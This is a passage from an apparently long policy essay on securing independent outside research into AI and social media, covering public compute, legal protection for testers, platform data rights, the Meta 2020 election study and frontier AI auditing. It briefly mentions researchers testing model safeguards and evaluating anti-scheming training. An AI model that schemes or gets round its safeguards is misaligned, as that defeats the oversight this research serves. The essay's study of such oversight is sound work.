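The process can also be slow. GAO's *Air Quality Standards*, a 1986 review by the US Congress's auditors, counted 49 projects with an estimated cost of $15 million and found that the institute had completed four of them in its first six years. An AI developer might replace its leading model several times in that period.

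An AI version would face two further difficulties. Scientists can't examine an unreleased model without the developer's help, whereas they can measure exhaust fumes with their own instruments. The institute's two main funders often want different answers, which balances their influence. A government that promotes its national AI industry might not provide the same balance, so an AI fund would need other donors too.

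### Public compute and protection for testers

Public compute lets researchers run large experiments without asking a developer for machines. The United States began piloting its National AI Research Resource in January 2024. A federal task force had proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years, but the pilot relied on existing government machines and donations from companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. By the autumn of 2025, the pilot had supported more than 400 research teams.

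Britain and the EU have bought supercomputers. Isambard-AI in Bristol, part of Britain's AI Research Resource, opened in July 2025 with 5,448 advanced Nvidia processors. JUPITER in Germany has about 24,000, which AI researchers share with climate scientists and others. Some developers train models on more than 100,000 processors.

These machines can be useful for safety research even though they are too small to reproduce the largest commercial models. A group with 1% of Isambard-AI would have about 54 processors, nearly eight times as many as a safety fellow could rent for $15,000 a month. The group could retrain a medium-sized open-weight model and look for the cause of a fault. Taxpayers pay for this independence, and a public body decides who gets time on the machines.

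A commercial model's terms of use may prohibit attempts to get round its safeguards, so the developer could close the account of a researcher who tests the model, or sue them. In March 2024 more than 100 researchers signed an open letter asking AI companies to promise not to take either action against people who test in good faith and report faults responsibly.

Social media companies have used such powers. Facebook acted against New York University's Ad Observatory mainly by threatening legal action and closing researchers' accounts, which Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe as legal action. X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate after it reported a rise in hate speech. A judge dismissed the case in 2024, but a small university group might have given up long before then. X also told some researchers to delete their data or pay $42,000 a month.

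American law only partly protects testers. Since 2022, the Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the main computer crime law. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it may not cover someone who tests for bias or bad medical advice instead of security weaknesses.

Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for testers and auditors who follow established good practice. That condition would help a developer distinguish researchers from criminals posing as researchers. But a developer that defined good practice itself could exclude its critics. A public body could write the definition instead. The protection would also have to cover account closures, since a researcher who can't be sued may still lose access.

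### A right to platform data

The EU has gone further for social media and search. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to give approved researchers data for studying risks to society. National regulators vet the applicants, who must disclose their funding and be independent of commercial interests. Researchers can ask for public posts and internal data, including information on how a platform's algorithms select content.

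This duty is binding, but platforms have not made data access easy. Heiss and Freiling cite early findings that many platforms interpreted eligibility rules narrowly, delayed or rejected applications without a clear reason, and documented their data poorly. In October 2025 the European Commission reached a preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to obtain public data. That December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers.

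Approved researchers may also receive incomplete data without knowing it. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) compared posts shown to test accounts on TikTok and Instagram around the 2024 American and 2025 German elections with what researchers could download through the platforms' official research channels. It found that the platforms' filters removed some of the material. Such tests are important for enforcing a legal right to data, because a regulator can't easily punish an omission that nobody has detected.

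Article 40 covers an AI developer only if it runs a large platform or search engine. It doesn't give anyone the right to test an unreleased model. It gives researchers data but no power to change what users see, so they still need the company's cooperation to run an experiment on its platform.

### The Facebook and Instagram election study

The best-documented attempt to protect outside researchers during such an experiment is a study of the 2020 American presidential election. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) calls it the most notable case of a platform opening its experimental tools to academics. Facebook (2020), now Meta, announced the project that August, barely two months before the election.

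Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the outside team and selected 15 other academics, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. The members already had links to Social Science One, an earlier data-sharing scheme with Facebook. Meta paid for the study, but the academics took no money from the company for their work. Some disclosed that Meta had previously paid for them to attend its events.

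The partners agreed on several protections:

- The academics had the final say over the research design, analysis and wording of the papers.
- They published their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance, a practice called preregistration.
- Meta could not veto a result because it disliked it, though it could refuse work on privacy or legal grounds.
- Meta employees outside the research team could not see the results until shortly before publication.
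- Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project and was free to criticise it in public.

Users consented to take part in experiments. Some stopped using Facebook or Instagram for a time. Others saw the newest posts first, instead of the order Meta's algorithm chose. The first four papers appeared in July 2023. The changes affected what people saw but had little measurable effect on their political attitudes.

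Wagner observed more than 500 hours of meetings and conducted 41 interviews. He concluded that the research was rigorous and trustworthy, but that the project should not be a model for others because the academics had "independence by permission". In *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, Hendrix (2023) interviewed him about his reasons.

The academics could check the code and watch Meta's researchers run it on a shared screen, but only Meta held the raw data on individual users. Their access also depended on asking the right questions. One team asked for data on who followed whom, and Meta refused. After a journal had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that the company could have supplied network data, and that another team on the project had a different kind. Wagner could not tell whether this was a misunderstanding or whether Meta's staff had held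 something back.

Meta also influenced the order of publication. Its researchers recommended finishing the experiments first, and told Wagner they expected these papers to show the smallest effects. This made practical sense because experiments were quicker to analyse than the other studies, but it meant the first headlines suggested Facebook was not to blame for polarisation.

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the papers added to evidence that its platforms alone did not cause harmful polarisation. The journal *Science* objected to his interpretation, and Wagner agreed. The experiments lasted only about three months, so they could not measure the effect of years of use. They also took place during a bitter campaign, when attitudes were unlikely to soften.

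### The dispute over the news feed result

One of the four papers was later disputed. Guess and colleagues compared Meta's usual feed with a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December 2020. They reported that the share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the usual feed.

But the usual feed changed during the experiment, because Meta made 63 emergency changes around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud and other harmful content. The paper did not report these changes. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) examined a separate set of Meta data and found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% in a period that overlapped with the experiment.

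As a rough calculation, suppose the chronological feed contained 100 untrustworthy posts for every 59 in the algorithmic feed. If the emergency changes had reduced the algorithmic feed's count by 24% throughout, the ordinary algorithm would have shown about 78. That is 22% fewer than the chronological feed, about half the reported difference.

The true size of the correction is uncertain. The changes covered only part of the experiment, which would make the correction smaller, and the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently. But false claims about the election may also have surged at the time, hiding some of the changes' effect. In *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*, Jackson (2024) could describe only 12 of the 63 changes, using a leaked congressional memo he had helped to write. Meta ended several of the 12 by early December and restored them after the attack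 on the Capitol on 6 January.

Guess and colleagues replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm in use at the time, and had warned that a different algorithm might give different results. They stood by their overall conclusions. Meta said it had been open about the emergency measures. According to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*, Wagner told the editor of *Science* that Facebook had announced changes publicly but that the researchers had said little about them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues overstate the case when they call the measures secret, but the public still doesn't know the dates and effects of most of them.

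The dispute weakens the finding about what users saw more than the finding about their attitudes. As a safeguard, preregistration committed the academics to a plan but did not stop Meta from changing the product they were studying, and an observer could not expose a problem that hardly anyone discussed. Bagchi and colleagues could check the result because Meta had shared a different dataset with them and had no role in their analysis, but Meta had not updated that dataset since 2022.

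The arrangement also took a lot of money and time. Meta paid for large surveys and its own research staff, and the academics spent years on the project that they could have spent on other subjects. They used university resources to hire assistants and a public relations firm, which researchers in poorer countries could rarely do. Meta did not set up a similar partnership for the 2024 election.

An AI developer could update a model while outsiders were evaluating it. Evaluators should therefore get a dated list of every change to the model and its safeguards, including changes the developer thinks are irrelevant. This would take little extra work, because developers already need such records to run their systems.

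### Better contracts for students and universities

Contract reform would help when a company has already granted access. Current contract templates can allow long or even indefinite publication delays. A simple reform would give the company 90 days to repair a fault, with one 90-day extension if it can show that users are still at risk, after which the university could publish.

Under this rule, the developer could block the cyberattack finding of Leila, the invented student, for about six months at most, instead of indefinitely. The main drawback would be for developers, which would lose control of some trade secrets. Some might respond by sharing less with universities. Public funders could reduce that risk by requiring the same clause in every project they support, so that a company could not avoid it by choosing a more compliant university.

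A safety exception to confidentiality would let researchers disclose urgent dangers. There is a precedent in medicine. In 1996 Nancy Olivieri, a doctor in Toronto, came to believe that a drug she was testing could harm patients. Its maker, Apotex, stopped the trials and threatened legal action if she told patients, but she told them anyway. In 2001 the University of Toronto and its teaching hospitals adopted a policy against contract clauses that prevent researchers from disclosing such risks.

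An AI clause could let a researcher report a serious fault to a regulator or government safety institute at once, and warn the public if the developer failed to act within a fixed time. The clause would need to define "serious fault" clearly, because a false alarm could hurt a company and disclosing a real fault could help attackers. Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law has protected some developer employees who report catastrophic risks. A doctoral student who is not an employee would need that protection written into her contract.

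Students should also be able to change topic or supervisor, as they can at the Shanghai Innovation Institute, without losing their income. A CIFRE student who leaves the company usually loses the salary that supports the doctorate.

A reserve fund could close this gap cheaply. Suppose a programme has 100 students, each costing €42,300 a year in salary and social charges for three years. If ten of them needed a year's support after leaving a company, their support would cost €423,000, about 3% of the programme's total employment cost. Companies might object to paying for students who leave them, so the state or the university would probably have to finance the fund.

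None of these clauses would reveal a study that a company cancelled after seeing early results. Registers like those for medical trials could help expose such studies. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest that the law could at least require technology companies to disclose what experiments they run on people, even if they keep the results private. They accept that this might discourage some internal research. For AI safety, a register would be most useful for tests that a developer later relies on to claim that a model is safe.

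### Audits, voluntary and compulsory

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed frontier AI auditing, in which auditors would use confidential information to check a developer's safety claims. They would examine the whole organisation as well as its models. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as dependence on chatbots.

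The proposal defines four levels of assurance so that readers know how much an audit can establish. The first level matches the best current practice and would be the minimum for developers of advanced AI. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level for the leading companies in the near term. It gives auditors more internal information and makes them less reliant on what the company tells them. At the fourth level, auditors could rule out major deception by the company, but neither the third nor the fourth level is technically possible yet.

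Several rules would protect the auditors' independence:

- Lead auditors could not own shares directly in the company, and others would disclose theirs.
- Staff would observe a waiting period when they moved between auditors and developers, in either direction.
- Standard contracts would make it harder for a developer to look for a lenient auditor.
- The developer could correct factual errors, but the auditor would keep a record of its objections.
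- An oversight body could inspect the auditors and withdraw their accreditation.

The United States created a similar oversight body for financial auditors after the Enron accounting scandal. AI auditors have fewer possible clients, which makes financial independence harder. Other industries often treat a client as a threat to independence if it supplies 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. An auditor whose only clients were five AI developers paying equal fees would get 20% of its income from each.

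An audit can also go out of date within days if the developer changes the model. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each conclusion remains valid, and they want continuous monitoring to detect changes. Auditors would also check that the system they tested is the one customers receive. This check would address the problem with Meta's specially tuned Llama 4 model and the kind of change that complicated the election study. The company's board, and sometimes regulators, would receive the full report, and the public would receive a summary.

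Nobody has tested this system as a whole. It is still a proposal, and it would be voluntary, like most of the access evaluators have today. The White House agreement of September 2026 is also legally unenforceable.

Existing binding rules require less than the proposal does. California's frontier AI law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report how much outside evaluators helped assess a new model's catastrophic risks, but a developer could comply by reporting that none did. The EU's AI Act lets the European AI Office evaluate general-purpose models and appoint independent experts to do it, so these experts can get access without the developer's invitation.

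Illinois and California also adopted audit rules in 2026, but there is no record yet of how well they work. A legal duty can stop a developer from refusing an audit, but it protects independence only if the law also specifies who appoints the auditor, what the auditor may see and who can edit the report. Developers would pay the direct cost, which would burden small developers most unless the rules exempted those below a certain size.

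### Would strict separation leave outsiders with weaker models?

Many people who work with developers fear that stricter safeguards would keep outsiders from studying the most important systems. If universities refused all contact with companies, they could study only released or open-weight models, and only developers would examine the newest ones. Outside research might then be fully independent but cover models that no longer mattered much. Apollo could not have tested OpenAI's anti-scheming training if it had followed the same rule.

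This is a strong argument against a complete ban, but few critics propose one. Bak-Coleman and colleagues reject an "absolute firewall" because companies have data that academics can't get elsewhere and can put research into practice. Heiss and Freiling would limit collaboration to subjects without a conflict of interest, such as technical innovation. In AI, this limit would exclude many safety questions for which access is most valuable, so it works better as a rule for accepting money than access.

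Researchers can have access to a company's models or data without taking its money. METR refuses developers' money but uses their models, and the academics on the election study worked unpaid with Meta's data. The companies could still refuse access, but the researchers had one less reason to please them. Fixed publication terms could remove another reason.

A legal right of access would go further, but it would create security and privacy risks, because unreleased models are valuable to thieves and records of conversations contain private information. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest secure rooms like those where researchers use confidential US census data, with an independent board deciding who may enter. AI researchers would also need enough compute inside the room to run the model, and staff who could tell whether the developer had supplied the right version.

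Research on weaker models is useful in the meantime. Anyone with the compute can use open-weight models to run experiments like the one on subliminal learning. The results might not hold for a more capable system, but evaluators with better access can use them to decide what to look for.
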